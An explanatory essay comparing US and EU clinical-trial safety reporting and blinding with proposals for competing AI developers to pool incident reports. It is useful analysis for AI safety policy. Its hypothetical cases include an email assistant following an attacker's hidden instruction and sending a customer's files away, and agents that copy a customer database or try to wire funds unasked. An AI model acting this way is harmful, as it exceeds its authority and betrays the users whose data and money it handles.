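# Sharing safety signals among competing AI developers: the comparison with clinical trials

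## How safety reports travel in a drug trial, and what is proposed for AI

A safety signal is evidence, from one telling case or a pattern of cases, that a product may be causing a harm. A company that tests a new drug on people must look for such signals while the trial is running. In the United States, it must send the important ones within days to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, and to every doctor giving the drug in its trials. AI developers discover some harms only after release, when many people use a system in ways its developer never tested. But these developers compete, and each sees mostly its own incidents. Pooling their reports would let every participating developer learn from all of them, and each report would include enough detail to identify the system involved.

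In a drug trial, a company ordinarily sends safety reports to its own trial sites and to the regulator, but not to its rivals. Drug trials are therefore a less direct model for sharing safety signals among competing AI developers than they may seem.

### One serious event, step by step

Every trial has a sponsor, the company or institution that runs it and is responsible for its safety. The sponsor supplies the drug to investigators, the doctors who conduct the trial at each site. Before a US trial of a new drug begins, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The main reporting duties come with that application and appear in section 312.32 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as eCFR's *IND safety reporting*.

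Suppose a participant at one site is hospitalized with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. This is an adverse event, which means any harm to a participant after treatment, "whether or not considered drug related". Under a neighboring section of the eCFR, investigators must report any serious adverse event to the sponsor immediately, without waiting to settle the cause, and must include their assessment of whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. In draft guidance for investigators, FDA interpreted "immediately" as generally no longer than one calendar day, according to *FDA drafts safety reporting guidance*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

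The sponsor then has three things to decide.

1. Is the event serious? It is if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital admission or a longer stay, lasting incapacity, or a birth defect. Doctors may also count an event that needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. The liver patient is in hospital, so the answer is yes.
2. Is it unexpected? The sponsor checks the investigator brochure, the document that tells investigators what the sponsor knows about the drug's risks. An event is unexpected if the brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a milder or vaguer form. Liver damage is the regulation's own example: if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, necrosis is unexpected.
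3. Is it a suspected reaction, meaning that some evidence points to the drug as the cause? A single case can be enough when the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, and the regulation gives hepatic injury as an instance.

Common events are harder to attribute to the drug. In a trial of older people, some participants will have heart attacks whatever they take, so a single heart attack is weak evidence that the drug caused it. The sponsor has to compare how often heart attacks occur in the treated group and in a control group. In the US, the sponsor makes the judgment about cause, even if the investigator disagrees. FDA's draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) notes that the international guideline differs by allowing a report to be based on either the sponsor's or the investigator's opinion.

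The hepatic necrosis meets all three conditions, so the sponsor must send an expedited safety report to FDA and all participating investigators within 15 calendar days of determining that the event qualifies. If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must also notify FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. The 7-day requirement mentions only FDA, so investigators at other sites may learn of a death later than FDA does. Because the 15-day period starts with the sponsor's own determination, a slow determination delays the warning, although the regulation requires prompt review.

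In the report, the sponsor must also identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyze the new reaction in light of them. It must report findings from animal tests, laboratory tests and other studies, including those conducted by others, that suggest a significant risk to people. It must also report any clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction already on its list. A sponsor that finds an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the trials that pose it within five working days of deciding that they should stop. It then informs FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who ever took part.

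European law uses the same reporting chain with tighter deadlines. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) ordinarily gives investigators 24 hours to report a serious event, and it counts both the 7-day and the 15-day deadlines from when the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction. Sponsors report to a database run by the European Medicines Agency, which forwards the reports to the member states concerned.

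Many sponsors also appoint a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews results while the trial runs and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. In a blinded trial, where participants and doctors do not know who is taking the drug, this committee is often the only group that can see the unblinded results, which show who received what. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), another draft guidance, recommends that the committee be independent of the sponsor. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research conducted without every participant's consent, but FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness. *The rationale and study design of two phase II trials* describes a typical arrangement in company-sponsored trials of a drug for a complication of liver cirrhosis. A statistician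 and physicians with experience of cirrhosis meet every quarter, see the unblinded safety data and can recommend ending a trial. No patient-level data go to third parties while the trials run.

### Who is on the list, and who is not

In the US rule, "all participating investigators" means every investigator to whom the sponsor is providing the drug. A warning from one trial can therefore reach investigators in another, provided that both trials use the same sponsor's drug. Investigators must also pass the reports on to the ethics boards that approved the research, as NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* explains. A participant can ask FDA for any safety report about the drug's use in their own case.

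Rival sponsors are not among the required recipients of safety reports. FDA will not disclose that an application exists unless someone has already made it public. The European regulation goes a little further by requiring a sponsor to report some reactions from another sponsor's trials of the same active substance outside the EU, but only if the two belong to the same parent company or have a formal agreement to develop a medicine jointly.

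Only the regulator sees safety reports from different companies. If two rivals are testing chemically similar drugs and each has one patient with liver failure, the FDA may connect the two cases, while each company knows only about its own. A sponsor must review safety information about its drug from any source, including unpublished papers it receives, but its competitors have no duty to send it anything.

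Sites running a trial for the same sponsor also do not compete the way two drug companies do. They give people the same product, so an investigator who reports a liver failure does not give other sites a commercial advantage.

### What researchers have proposed for AI

Several authors have already compared AI incident reporting with drug safety reporting. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published a policy brief, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, in June 2025, and a longer academic paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues followed that October. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) examined 11 reporting systems in medicine, transport, cybersecurity and AI, and used them to design one for AI. Under its proposal, core developers would have to report a narrow class of severe events to government, while users and businesses that build on the models could report lesser harms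 voluntarily. A central intake point would pass reports to the agency with the relevant expertise, and developers would learn from one another through anonymized summaries and trend analyses. Companies that reported promptly could receive some protection from punishment, unless they had engaged in willful negligence or misconduct.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub where people would report AI failures, accidents and security breaches to the federal government, probably to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares design choices, such as whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency should run a reporting system and when reporting should be mandatory.

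The FDA systems that Gailmard and colleagues take as precedents cover products already on the market. One of them, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, is open to the public, so a drug company can look up reports about a competitor's drug once it is marketed, though it could not see such reports during the trial. Gailmard and colleagues also list earlier academic proposals for AI: mandatory disclosure of adverse events, transparency reports, structured incident reports and duties for particular sectors. None of these proposals includes direct pooling among rivals modeled on a clinical trial, and Gailmard and colleagues do not propose it either.

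The terms of the AI proposal have to come from the drug trial rule. Each report would cover a deployment incident, meaning a harm or near miss involving an AI system in real use.

| | US drug trial | The same rule for AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | The sponsor, after hearing from an investigator | Each developer, after hearing from users or business customers, or from its own monitoring |
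| About what | Serious, unexpected, suspected reactions to the drug | Serious, unexpected deployment incidents that the AI system plausibly helped to cause |
| To whom | FDA and all investigators using the sponsor's drug | A government body and all other participating developers |
| How fast | 15 days from the sponsor's determination; for deaths and threats to life, also 7 days from first receipt, to FDA | 15 days from the developer's determination; for deaths and threats to life, also 7 days from first receipt, to the government body |
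| Identifying what | The drug under test | The developer, the model version and the safeguards in place |

The main difference, shown in the row on recipients, is that the people who get the warning in a trial work with the sponsor, while under the AI proposal they would be competing with the developer for customers.

### The argument from analogy

Written out in full, the case for copying the trial rule has five premises.

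1. Fast notice of serious, unexpected and suspected reactions protects the people in a trial.
2. An AI deployment resembles a trial in the respects that make this notice useful: many people use a product whose harms nobody fully knows, and the evidence of harm is spread over many places.
3. Rival developers can do with a report what the sites of one sponsor do with it, which is to recognize the hazard and act on it.
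4. The law allows competitors to exchange such reports.
5. Developers would report promptly and truthfully, even when the report embarrasses them.

If all five premises hold, competing developers could pool their incident reports, and this would make the people who use their systems safer. But one premise can fail even if the others hold. For example, a pool could be lawful and honest but contain nothing its members can use.

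The support for premise 1 is mostly an explanation of how safety reports could prevent injuries. FDA's 2021 draft says that timely reports allow the agency to consider changes to a trial and investigators to make whatever changes their patients need. This explanation does not measure how often warnings prevent injuries. The draft also treats the limit to serious and unexpected reactions as part of what makes the system work, because it lets everyone concentrate on the important cases.

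Premise 3 looks the most open to challenge. When an investigator reads about hepatic necrosis at another site, the report concerns the same drug the investigator is testing, and the response can be as simple as ordering liver tests for everyone taking it. A developer that reads about a rival's incident has a different model with different safeguards, and must first find out whether the hazard carries over. Drug regulators do not assume that a reaction carries over between related drugs. Under the US definition, a reaction still counts as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as something that occurs with that class of drugs, and not with the particular drug under test. Evidence about a related drug is a reason to look for the reaction, but the sponsor must still report the first case in its own drug as unexpected. Some AI hazards, such as a trick that gets past the safeguards of several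 chatbots, probably carry over better than side effects do, but that has to be shown for each hazard.

The most obvious differences between a drug trial and a deployed AI system are a problem for Premise 2. A trial has a written protocol that sets out roughly how many people will take the drug, what kind of people they are, what investigators will observe and how long the study will last. Participants give informed consent. Investigators may give the drug only to people under their own or a colleague's supervision, and they keep a case history for each one. A deployed AI system has no protocol, no such consent, no fixed population and no planned end. Nobody examines its users on a schedule, and the developer may change the model while they are using it.

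The lack of a fixed population in AI weakens the analogy most. A drug trial's sponsor knows how many people took the drug, so it can turn a count of liver injuries into a rate and compare that rate with the control group's. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such a denominator as an unsolved problem in their own scheme, because without figures on how widely a model is used, or how often people enter a given type of prompt, it is hard to tell from incident reports how likely a harm is or what caused it. Adding reports from five more developers would not fix this unless they also disclosed how much people use their systems.

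## What "unblinded" means in a trial and in an AI deployment

Blinding makes it hard to compare a treated group with a control group, because it often keeps the sponsor's staff, as well as participants and investigators, from knowing who received which treatment. A computer randomly assigns each participant to the drug or to a placebo, an inactive copy that looks the same, and almost nobody sees the list. In *POINTER*, a trial of a drug's effect on kidney function, the participants, investigators, site staff and sponsor's representatives don't know the assignments. Only the person who prepares the doses, usually a pharmacist, receives them, through an automated message.

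### Why trials hide the treatment

An investigator who knows that a patient is taking the new drug may look harder for side effects, blame the drug for an ordinary headache, or give the patient extra care. A participant who discovers that the tablets are placebo may leave the trial. The sponsor's staff, if they can see which group is doing better, may be tempted to change the trial in the drug's favor. Each of these behaviors can create a difference between the groups that the drug did not cause, and statisticians may be unable to remove it afterward.

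The risk is greatest when the sponsor's staff see results for whole groups. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* covers trials whose design can change in response to early results. For these trials, FDA thinks a sponsor can limit the risk most easily by having no access to interim comparisons between groups.

Safety reports can also break the blind, because a report that a drug injured a patient reveals what that patient was taking. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a resource from the drug industry groups ACRO and TransCelerate, therefore lists controlled distribution of these reports as a protection. It also advises sponsors to document every unblinding, including accidental ones, and to assess the effect on the trial's results.

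### One patient's treatment or a whole group's totals

In the case of the participant with hepatic necrosis, the sponsor's safety staff look up only that person's treatment. If it was placebo, FDA advises against an expedited report, because the drug cannot have caused the injury. If it was the drug, the sponsor must report the case, and the report normally reveals the treatment to FDA and to all participating investigators.

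FDA expects this to do little damage because such cases should be rare. Its earlier draft guidance, *Safety Assessment for IND Safety Reporting* (2015), adds that these patients often leave the trial at the time of the event, when most of their data has already been collected under full blinding.

Investigators can also unblind a patient in an emergency. In *Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)*, each investigator has a sealed envelope for every patient and opens it only if the patient's safety depends on knowing the treatment. The system is designed so that nobody can break the blind undetected.

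European law is stricter about who learns which treatment a participant received. Under an annex to the EU's clinical trials regulation, the sponsor unblinds only the affected participant's treatment before reporting a suspected reaction. The investigators, monitors and managers running the trial stay blinded, as do the people who will analyze its results. Only those who handle safety reports, evaluate safety during the trial or sit on the data monitoring committee may see the treatment. An investigator at another site would normally learn that the liver patient was taking the drug in a US trial, but ordinarily not in a European one.

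European sponsors may also have to look up the treatments of more patients. Ball explains in *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* that EU regulators want every individual case that either the sponsor or the investigator suspects, because they worry that a sponsor alone could miss a signal.

A common event such as a heart attack calls for a different kind of unblinding, because somebody has to count the events in each group. That count compares the drug with the placebo, which is the comparison blinding is meant to hide, so FDA wants only people who do not conduct or analyze the trial to make it. They may be members of the data monitoring committee, outside experts, or sponsor employees behind a firewall, meaning they do not share what they see with colleagues who run the trial. They should see which treatment each person who had the event received and any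 closely related medical data, but nothing about whether the drug works. If the count leads to a safety report, the sponsor can send investigators a written summary instead of a form for each patient, so that dozens of treatment assignments do not reach the sites.

*Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* recommends a similar separation for committee meetings. Independent statisticians prepare a blinded report for the open session and an unblinded one for the closed session.

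### Thirty events among 2,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people take a drug, 1,000 take a placebo, and 30 of the 2,000 have heart attacks. Blinded staff can see the total but not how many were in each group, so they can only compare the total with the background rate, which is how often heart attacks would happen without the drug.

If the background rate is 1%, we would expect 20 heart attacks, and the 30 observed make the drug look harmful, because chance alone would produce 30 or more only about one time in fifty. If the background rate is 1.5%, we would expect 30, and nothing looks wrong. The conclusion depends on a difference of half a percentage point in the estimated background rate, which usually comes from other groups of patients.

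Knowing which treatment each of those 30 people received makes the background rate much less important. Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same underlying risk, so a split of 20 on the drug and 10 on placebo suggests that the drug raises the risk, while a split of 15 to 15 does not.

| Predicted background rate | 20 on the drug, 10 on placebo | 15 on the drug, 15 on placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
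| 1% (20 events expected) | The total looks high, and unblinding points to the drug | The total looks high, but unblinding suggests that the prediction was too low or that something else affected both groups |
| 1.5% (30 events expected) | The total looks normal, so nobody unblinds and the sponsor misses the harm | The total looks normal, and nothing points to the drug |

The missed harm at the lower left can easily happen. Suppose the sponsor takes its predicted rate of 1.5% from the general population, but the trial has enrolled healthier people whose true rate is 1%. The placebo group has 10 heart attacks, and the drug doubles the risk, so the group taking it has 20. The total is 30, as the sponsor predicted. FDA warns in its 2021 draft that this kind of check is less sensitive when the prediction is based on a less healthy population than the one enrolled.

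A split of 20 to 10 could still be due to chance. If the drug had no effect, each heart attack would be equally likely to occur in either group, and at least 20 of the 30 would occur in the drug group about 5% of the time. A sponsor that tracked 20 different kinds of event at this frequency would expect about one such split from a harmless drug. FDA therefore asks sponsors to use medical judgment as well as counts, and to consider whether higher doses bring more events, whether the timing fits, whether other trials show the same increase, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible. It also warns that waiting for a statistically significant difference may delay a report too long when other evidence already points to the drug.

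### How FDA's advice has changed

A sponsor can check the totals for harm in two ways. It can watch the blinded total and unblind only when that total is well above the prediction, or it can have a separate team compare the groups at regular intervals. FDA has changed how strongly it favors regular comparisons.

In 2011 the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership of FDA, companies, universities and patient groups, surveyed sponsors' safety teams. Most compared the overall event rate in their ongoing trials with historical rates. Most also reported that they did not check unblinded data from blinded trials for differences between groups, so they could have missed the doubled heart attack risk in the example.

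FDA responded in its 2015 draft by recommending that each sponsor appoint a safety assessment committee, separate from the trial staff, to review the drug's safety across all its trials. FDA wrote that "the preferred approach is to regularly perform unblinded comparisons", because predicted rates are uncertain and hard to set for every event. It pointed out to sponsors worried about trial integrity that people had long opened trial databases to prepare material for data monitoring committees.

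Some in the industry saw the new committee as redundant, as Lindsay noted in *Updated FDA Guidance on Sponsor Responsibilities for IND Safety Assessments* (2021), a law firm's client alert. FDA withdrew the 2015 draft and issued another in 2021, which dropped the focus on that committee and the overall preference for regular comparisons. FDA now preferred them only when the sponsor could not predict rates accurately, and it insisted on a complete firewall around whoever made them. For less common events, such as hip fractures in a short trial, it suggested that a sponsor might unblind after four or five.

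FDA published the final guidance in December 2025. Its changes from the draft include revised approaches to analyzing totals, made "to reduce the need for unblinding to evaluate safety data" (Federal Register, 2025). The advice on single telling cases seems to have stayed the same. *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, a summary by Prometrika, which provides services to trial sponsors, gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. The sponsor should still break the blind before reporting such a case, and need not report it if the patient was taking placebo.

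Over ten years, FDA moved from recommending regular unblinded comparisons to looking for ways to need fewer of them, but it kept the duty to examine totals. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) concludes that the final guidance consolidated that duty, and that international guidelines still do not fully explain how to carry it out in a blinded trial without harming the trial. Less unblinding protects the trial's results but makes sponsors more dependent on predicted background rates, and the heart attack example shows how a wrong prediction can hide a real harm.

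### What is hidden in an AI deployment

An AI deployment usually doesn't conceal a treatment. There is no placebo, nobody assigns users to groups at random, and the developer can normally find out which version of its model produced an answer.

The two exceptions are A/B tests and staged rollouts. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The users often do not know which version they have, or even that a test is under way. If the developer records incidents by version, it can compare them as in the heart attack example, and telling users their version too early could distort the test much as early unblinding distorts a trial. In a staged rollout, a small share of users get a new version first. This also allows a comparison, but a weaker one if those users are volunteers or paying customers, who may use the system differently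 from other people.

Outside such tests, AI incident data is "unblinded" if it shows which developer, model version and safeguards were involved. This broader use makes it easy to confuse three kinds of secrecy.

Concealing which treatment each participant receives protects the comparison, because people cannot act on that information if they do not have it. Anonymity protects the person who reports a problem from blame or retaliation. Confidentiality restricts who may read the report or pass it on, which can protect trade secrets, users' privacy and details that would help an attacker.

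A drug safety report can treat the patient's treatment, the patient's identity and who receives the report separately. The liver patient's report reveals the treatment but omits the patient's name, and it goes to the regulator and the investigators but not to the public. An investigator can also reveal that a patient took the drug without revealing anything embarrassing about the hospital.

AI developers cannot separate the three so easily. The company that files a report usually also made the model, so naming the model identifies the company. A reporting system that promises developers anonymity must therefore also withhold the model's name. The anonymized summaries that Gailmard and colleagues propose for learning among developers would hide the model in this way. A confidential report can still name the model, as long as it goes only to a few people who have agreed not to pass it on.

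### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose an AI assistant reading a customer's email follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a message, and sends the customer's private files to the attacker. The developer could share this incident with other companies at four levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the report contains | What a recipient can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Event only | An AI system sent a customer's private files to an attacker | Search its own records for similar events |
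| 2. Plus type of system | It was an email assistant that could send messages without the user's approval | Test its own email assistants for the same failure |
| 3. Plus developer and model version | The developer's name and the exact version | Check whether its own products use that model, recognize duplicate reports, see whether incidents began with an update, and question the developer |
| 4. Plus safeguards and exposure | A filter for malicious messages was on, no approval step was in place, and customers used the assistant for 3 million sessions that month | Compare its own safeguards with the ones that failed, and calculate how often the incident happens |

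At Level 1, a recipient learns that such a thing can happen, but not whether it could happen in its own products.

A rival developer gains the most at level 2. It cannot fix the model that failed, but it can build a similar attack and try it on its own assistant. The name of the failed model's developer matters more to businesses that have built products on that model, because they need to know that the warning applies to them, and to anyone investigating the cause. If five reports of stolen files all involve one version of one model, that version is the likely cause, whereas five reports spread over several companies' models suggest a weakness that email assistants share.

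Level 4 adds exposure, meaning the amount of use during which the incidents occurred. This is the denominator missing from Gailmard and colleagues' scheme. Three incidents in 10,000 sessions is a rate of 300 per million, while three in 3 million is a rate of one per million. But level 4 is also the riskiest to share, since attackers can learn from it which defenses failed and competitors can learn how much customers use the product.

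Developers could also share these details in a different order. A report that described the failed safeguards without naming the developer might help a rival more than one that named the developer but didn't describe the safeguards.

Another option is to replace the developer's name with a fixed code, so that recipients can see that three incidents involved "developer A" without knowing who that is. Trials sometimes unblind in this gradual way. In *Coenzyme Q10 for Acute Stanford Type A Aortic Dissection*, a trial in people with a tear in the body's main artery, the statistician analyzes the results as group A and group B before anyone reveals which group took the active tablets.

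Codes offer limited protection, however. FDA's 2021 draft treats results on whether the drug works as unblinded even when they are labeled only "treatment groups A, B, or C", and it keeps them from the staff running the trial. One revealing detail can identify every group at once. Codes for AI developers would be just as easy to break, because only a few companies make the most advanced models, and a single incident already in the news could reveal who "developer A" was in every other report.

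### Whether the trial comparison still helps

One could object that AI has no blind to break, so comparing it with a trial only makes a commercial decision about secrecy sound scientific. Trials hide treatments to protect a randomized experiment, but an ordinary deployment contains no such experiment, so naming the model in an incident report doesn't spoil any results.

A defender of the comparison can reply that masking the developer, like blinding a trial, leaves people without a fact they need to interpret a warning. A safety reviewer who does not know whether the liver patient took the drug or the placebo cannot tell whether there is anything to report. Similarly, a company that reads about stolen files without learning which model was involved cannot tell whether its own products depend on that model, or whether it has already counted the incident.

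The reply is right about the drawbacks of hiding information, but it gives no reason to hide it. Researchers accept those drawbacks in a trial because blinding makes the results more trustworthy. Hiding an AI developer's identity mostly protects its reputation, legal position and business. Those interests may deserve protection, but protecting them needs a separate justification. FDA's recent effort to reduce unblinding is meant to protect trials, so it is no precedent for keeping AI developers' names out of incident reports.

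The more useful lesson from trials is that disclosure can be partial. Sponsors reveal one patient's treatment when necessary, and they give group totals to a small team not involved in running the trial. AI developers could similarly send a level 2 warning to every rival at once, and send the names, safeguards and usage figures to a smaller group that does not compete with any of them.

Hiding the developer's name could improve the evidence for one task, judging whether an AI system contributed to a harm. A reviewer who already distrusts a company may be quicker to blame its product. Reviewers could make this first judgment before learning the developer, version and safeguards, which they need later to work out what went wrong.

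## Which incidents are worth reporting

Judging whether a product contributed to a harm is also the hardest part of deciding whether to report it. The liver patient's case was tested for whether it was serious, unexpected and suspected to have been caused by the drug. Only the last test determines whether an incident is a safety signal. The other two determine how urgent the signal is and whether it is new. For example, if a tree falls on a participant's car and kills him, his death is serious and unexpected, but it isn't evidence about the drug. A mild rash caused by the drug is a signal, though it can wait for a routine update.

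### When one case is enough

A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome or agranulocytosis, a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection, is reason enough to suspect the drug. A torn tendon is weaker evidence because drugs seldom cause one. But few people in most trials would tear a tendon without the drug, so FDA accepts "one or more occurrences" as possible evidence. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, or CTTI (2015), advised sponsors that they would often need more than one case of this kind.

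A sponsor can tell almost nothing about whether a drug caused a single stroke or heart attack in an older patient until it compares the trial groups. The same is true when a tumor grows during a cancer trial.

FDA calls an event "expected" if the brochure already lists it as an effect of the drug, and "anticipated" if people in the trial would probably have it without the drug. A stroke in a trial of 75-year-olds is anticipated, but it is also unexpected if the brochure does not list strokes. Such a stroke is both serious and unexpected, so only the test of cause keeps it out of the expedited reports.

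The wording of that test can therefore greatly affect how many events sponsors report. FDA asks for evidence that suggests a causal relationship, while an international guideline on running trials refers to a reasonable possibility that "cannot be ruled out". Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said in WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022) that the two are not equivalent. Nobody can rule out that a drug contributed to a particular stroke, so a sponsor that follows the looser wording may report nearly every serious event.

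### The audit of FDA's cancer office

Before 2010, sponsors often sent FDA and investigators individual reports of heart attacks in elderly patients, deaths from the disease under study, and even the outcomes a trial was designed to count. In September 2010, FDA published a new rule, effective the following March. It set the standard sponsors now use to judge whether a drug caused an event, which includes comparing trial groups when the event is common. FDA expected the rule to reduce the number of reports by about 90%, according to the summary of a July 2015 CTTI meeting.

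In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016) found that FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 reports a year from 2006 to 2014. The number that commercial sponsors sent per drug application rose slightly after the rule, instead of falling as expected.

The team then checked a random sample of 160 of the office's 2015 reports against the rule. Only 38 passed all three tests, and 16 of those described anticipated events, leaving 22 informative reports, or 14% (Mezher, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, 2016). Meredith Chuk, a co-author of the paper, said in a talk that 54% of the uninformative reports concerned effects already listed in the drug's safety information, and that in half the sponsor had given no judgment about cause (Oncology Practice Management, *FDA Perspective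 on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*, 2017).

With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be from 9% to 20%, which is still low. The sample comes from one office, though, and cancer patients often become seriously ill from the disease itself, so sponsors in other fields may submit a higher share of informative reports. "Informative" means that a report met FDA's criteria, which doesn't show that it protected a patient.

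To learn whether the reports help, CTTI surveyed 201 investigators and other staff at cancer trial sites that receive them and interviewed 13 people from such sites. About 80% of those surveyed received more than 20 reports a month, and one in five said their site had at some point refused to process them. All but one of the interviewees said investigators sign the reports but typically don't read them, and none of the interviewees had ever used one to make patients safer. Investigators at one practice, Tennessee Oncology, went through more than 40,000 reports in 2014, an average of over 4,000 each.

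Survey respondents were less critical than the interviewees. Of 183 respondents, 69 found reports useful at least sometimes in caring for participants, even when the reports led to no change in the trial or its consent form. *Sponsors' and investigative staffs' perceptions of the current investigational new drug safety* (Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) explains that the interviewees were not a random sample, because CTTI had nominated them for their knowledge of the subject. The interviewees did praise one kind of message, the short alert that a sponsor emails when a serious, unexpected reaction to the drug will change the trial.

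### Why sponsors send too much

CTTI also surveyed 20 sponsors, 14 of them large, and interviewed seven safety executives from five global drug companies. According to Perez and colleagues, the sponsors' greatest difficulties were rules that differ between countries, judging whether a drug had caused an event, and fear of regulators. One slide at the 2015 meeting read, "No one wants to be cited for 'hiding' events". Some companies worried about being sued over a missed signal. Others did not like to contradict an investigator who had blamed the drug, although Byatt, Mileham and colleagues note in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution* that investigators often misclassify events as serious or wrongly attribute them to the drug.

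Sponsors have a reason to report too much, because sending a useless report does them little harm, while holding back one that later proves important may lead to an inspection or a lawsuit. Useless reports waste their readers' time, and Temple argued that a sponsor that forwards everything without analysis may also overlook the one event that matters. AI developers in a pool would have the same reason to send too much, and their readers would be engineers at rival companies, who have even less reason to be patient.

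Some sponsors fixed the problem. Merck cut the reports it sent to FDA and US investigators by more than 90% within six weeks. It hired enough qualified physicians to review cases, trained them to require evidence of cause, and sent follow-up reports only when they contained something a doctor could act on. Eli Lilly cut its reports by 50 to 80%. Before a trial starts, its teams list the serious events they anticipate and how often they expect to see them. If an event seems more frequent than expected, a small committee at least two levels removed from the drug's development team unblinds the cases and compares the groups. Between March 2011 and April 2015, these committees made 45 assessments covering 15 drugs, and 24 of them found a suspected reaction. A reviewer looking at the same cases one at a time could have missed many of these reactions.

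It is less clear whether reporting improved across the industry. Twelve of the 14 large companies in CTTI's survey said their volume of reports had fallen, but none of the six smaller ones did. Chuk said in 2017 that sponsors who invested in complying had seen drastic reductions. Five years later, Temple and a colleague were still answering questions about why so many uninformative reports arrived. (Their host, WCG, sells software that filters such reports.) *Eliminating Unnecessary Review of Offsite Adverse Event (Expedited IND Safety) Reports*, by Blair, Mercado and colleagues, found that most sponsors still sent everything to the University of Pennsylvania's cancer center. The center stopped accepting reports that failed the tests or came without an explanation and instructions from the sponsor. That removed nearly all of the work, and FDA inspectors raised no objection in three inspections.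 None of these sources repeated the 2015 audit, so the progress is hard to measure.

### Four AI incidents

The distinction between a telling case and a common one carries over to AI better than the medical definitions do.

| What one case shows | Drug trial | AI deployment | What a reviewer needs next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lot | Stevens-Johnson syndrome | An agent copies a customer database to an outside server, though nobody asked it to | The log of the agent's actions |
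| A little | A torn tendon | A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine | Many repeats of the same question |
| Almost nothing | A stroke in an older patient | A user in distress dies after weeks of conversations with a chatbot | The transcripts, and death rates among similar people |

In the first example, a company asks the agent to fix a bug, and the agent copies the customer database somewhere else. Ordinary bug-fixing software doesn't do this, so the background rate is close to zero and a single case deserves a report. The developer still has to check other explanations. The company may have forgotten how wide the agent's permissions were, or an attacker may have planted an instruction, as with the email assistant. Once a developer knows that its agents overstep in some small share of tasks, one more case adds little, and a rise in that share is what deserves a report.

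Wrong medical advice is common, and it comes from websites and doctors as well as chatbots, so a single complaint, like a single stroke in a clinical trial, may reveal little by itself. But a developer can follow up the complaint with a test that doctors can rarely run. When Lilly's reviewers judge a suspected reaction, one thing they consider is whether it went away after the patient stopped taking the drug. Giving the drug again would be a stronger test, but it could injure the patient. A developer can put the same question to the same version of the model 1,000 times without hurting anyone. If the model recommends the dangerous dose in 300 answers, the developer has turned one complaint into a signal in an afternoon. If it does so only once, the failure is rare, though it can still reach many people if millions ask similar questions.

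Repeating the test is harder when the model's answer depended on months of earlier messages, or when an agent was working with outside systems that have since changed. Developers would also have to keep old model versions available.

The death of a user in distress is the hardest case. OpenAI estimated in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that is over a million people a week. Some of them will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. Even at the world's average suicide rate, roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 of the 800 million users would die by suicide each week. A rule that asked developers to report every death in which a chatbot's influence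 "cannot be ruled out" could therefore produce a very large number of reports with almost no information about the chatbot.

Comparing suicide rates is also hard for chatbots. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are at much higher risk than the general public, so comparing the two groups would make even a helpful chatbot appear to cause deaths. A fairer comparison would be with equally distressed people who used a different version or no chatbot. A developer rarely has that information, and often never learns that a user has died.

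When a chatbot user dies by suicide, the developer has the transcript, which is an advantage over a drug trial, where nobody can watch a drug act inside the patient. If the chatbot explained a method of suicide or discouraged the person from telling their family, that behavior is a signal from a single case, even if nobody can establish that it caused the death. Developers could report the behavior at once and leave its effect on deaths to a slower study of rates. If the chatbot responded well and urged the person to seek help, the transcript would not justify an urgent report by itself, but the death should still be counted.

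The last case is a near miss. Suppose an agent tries to wire a company's savings to a stranger and a bank clerk stops the payment. A test based only on outcomes would exclude this incident because nobody lost anything. Under the drug rule, an event is also serious if doctors had to intervene to prevent a death or another listed outcome. An AI rule could similarly treat a near miss as serious if only an intervention or luck prevented serious harm. It would also need its own list of serious outcomes, since the medical list has no equivalent for theft, large financial losses or failures of essential services.

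### Unexpected compared with what

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the investigator's brochure. The nearest thing is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks the developer found.

If a trial has no investigator's brochure, FDA compares an adverse event with the risk information elsewhere in the sponsor's application, so a system card could in principle serve as the baseline for AI incidents. But a brochure must list the adverse events that the sponsor suspects or knows the drug causes, as Chuk explained, and the sponsor must update the list as it learns more. A system card mostly describes tests before release, in which an agent's failure shows that something could go wrong.

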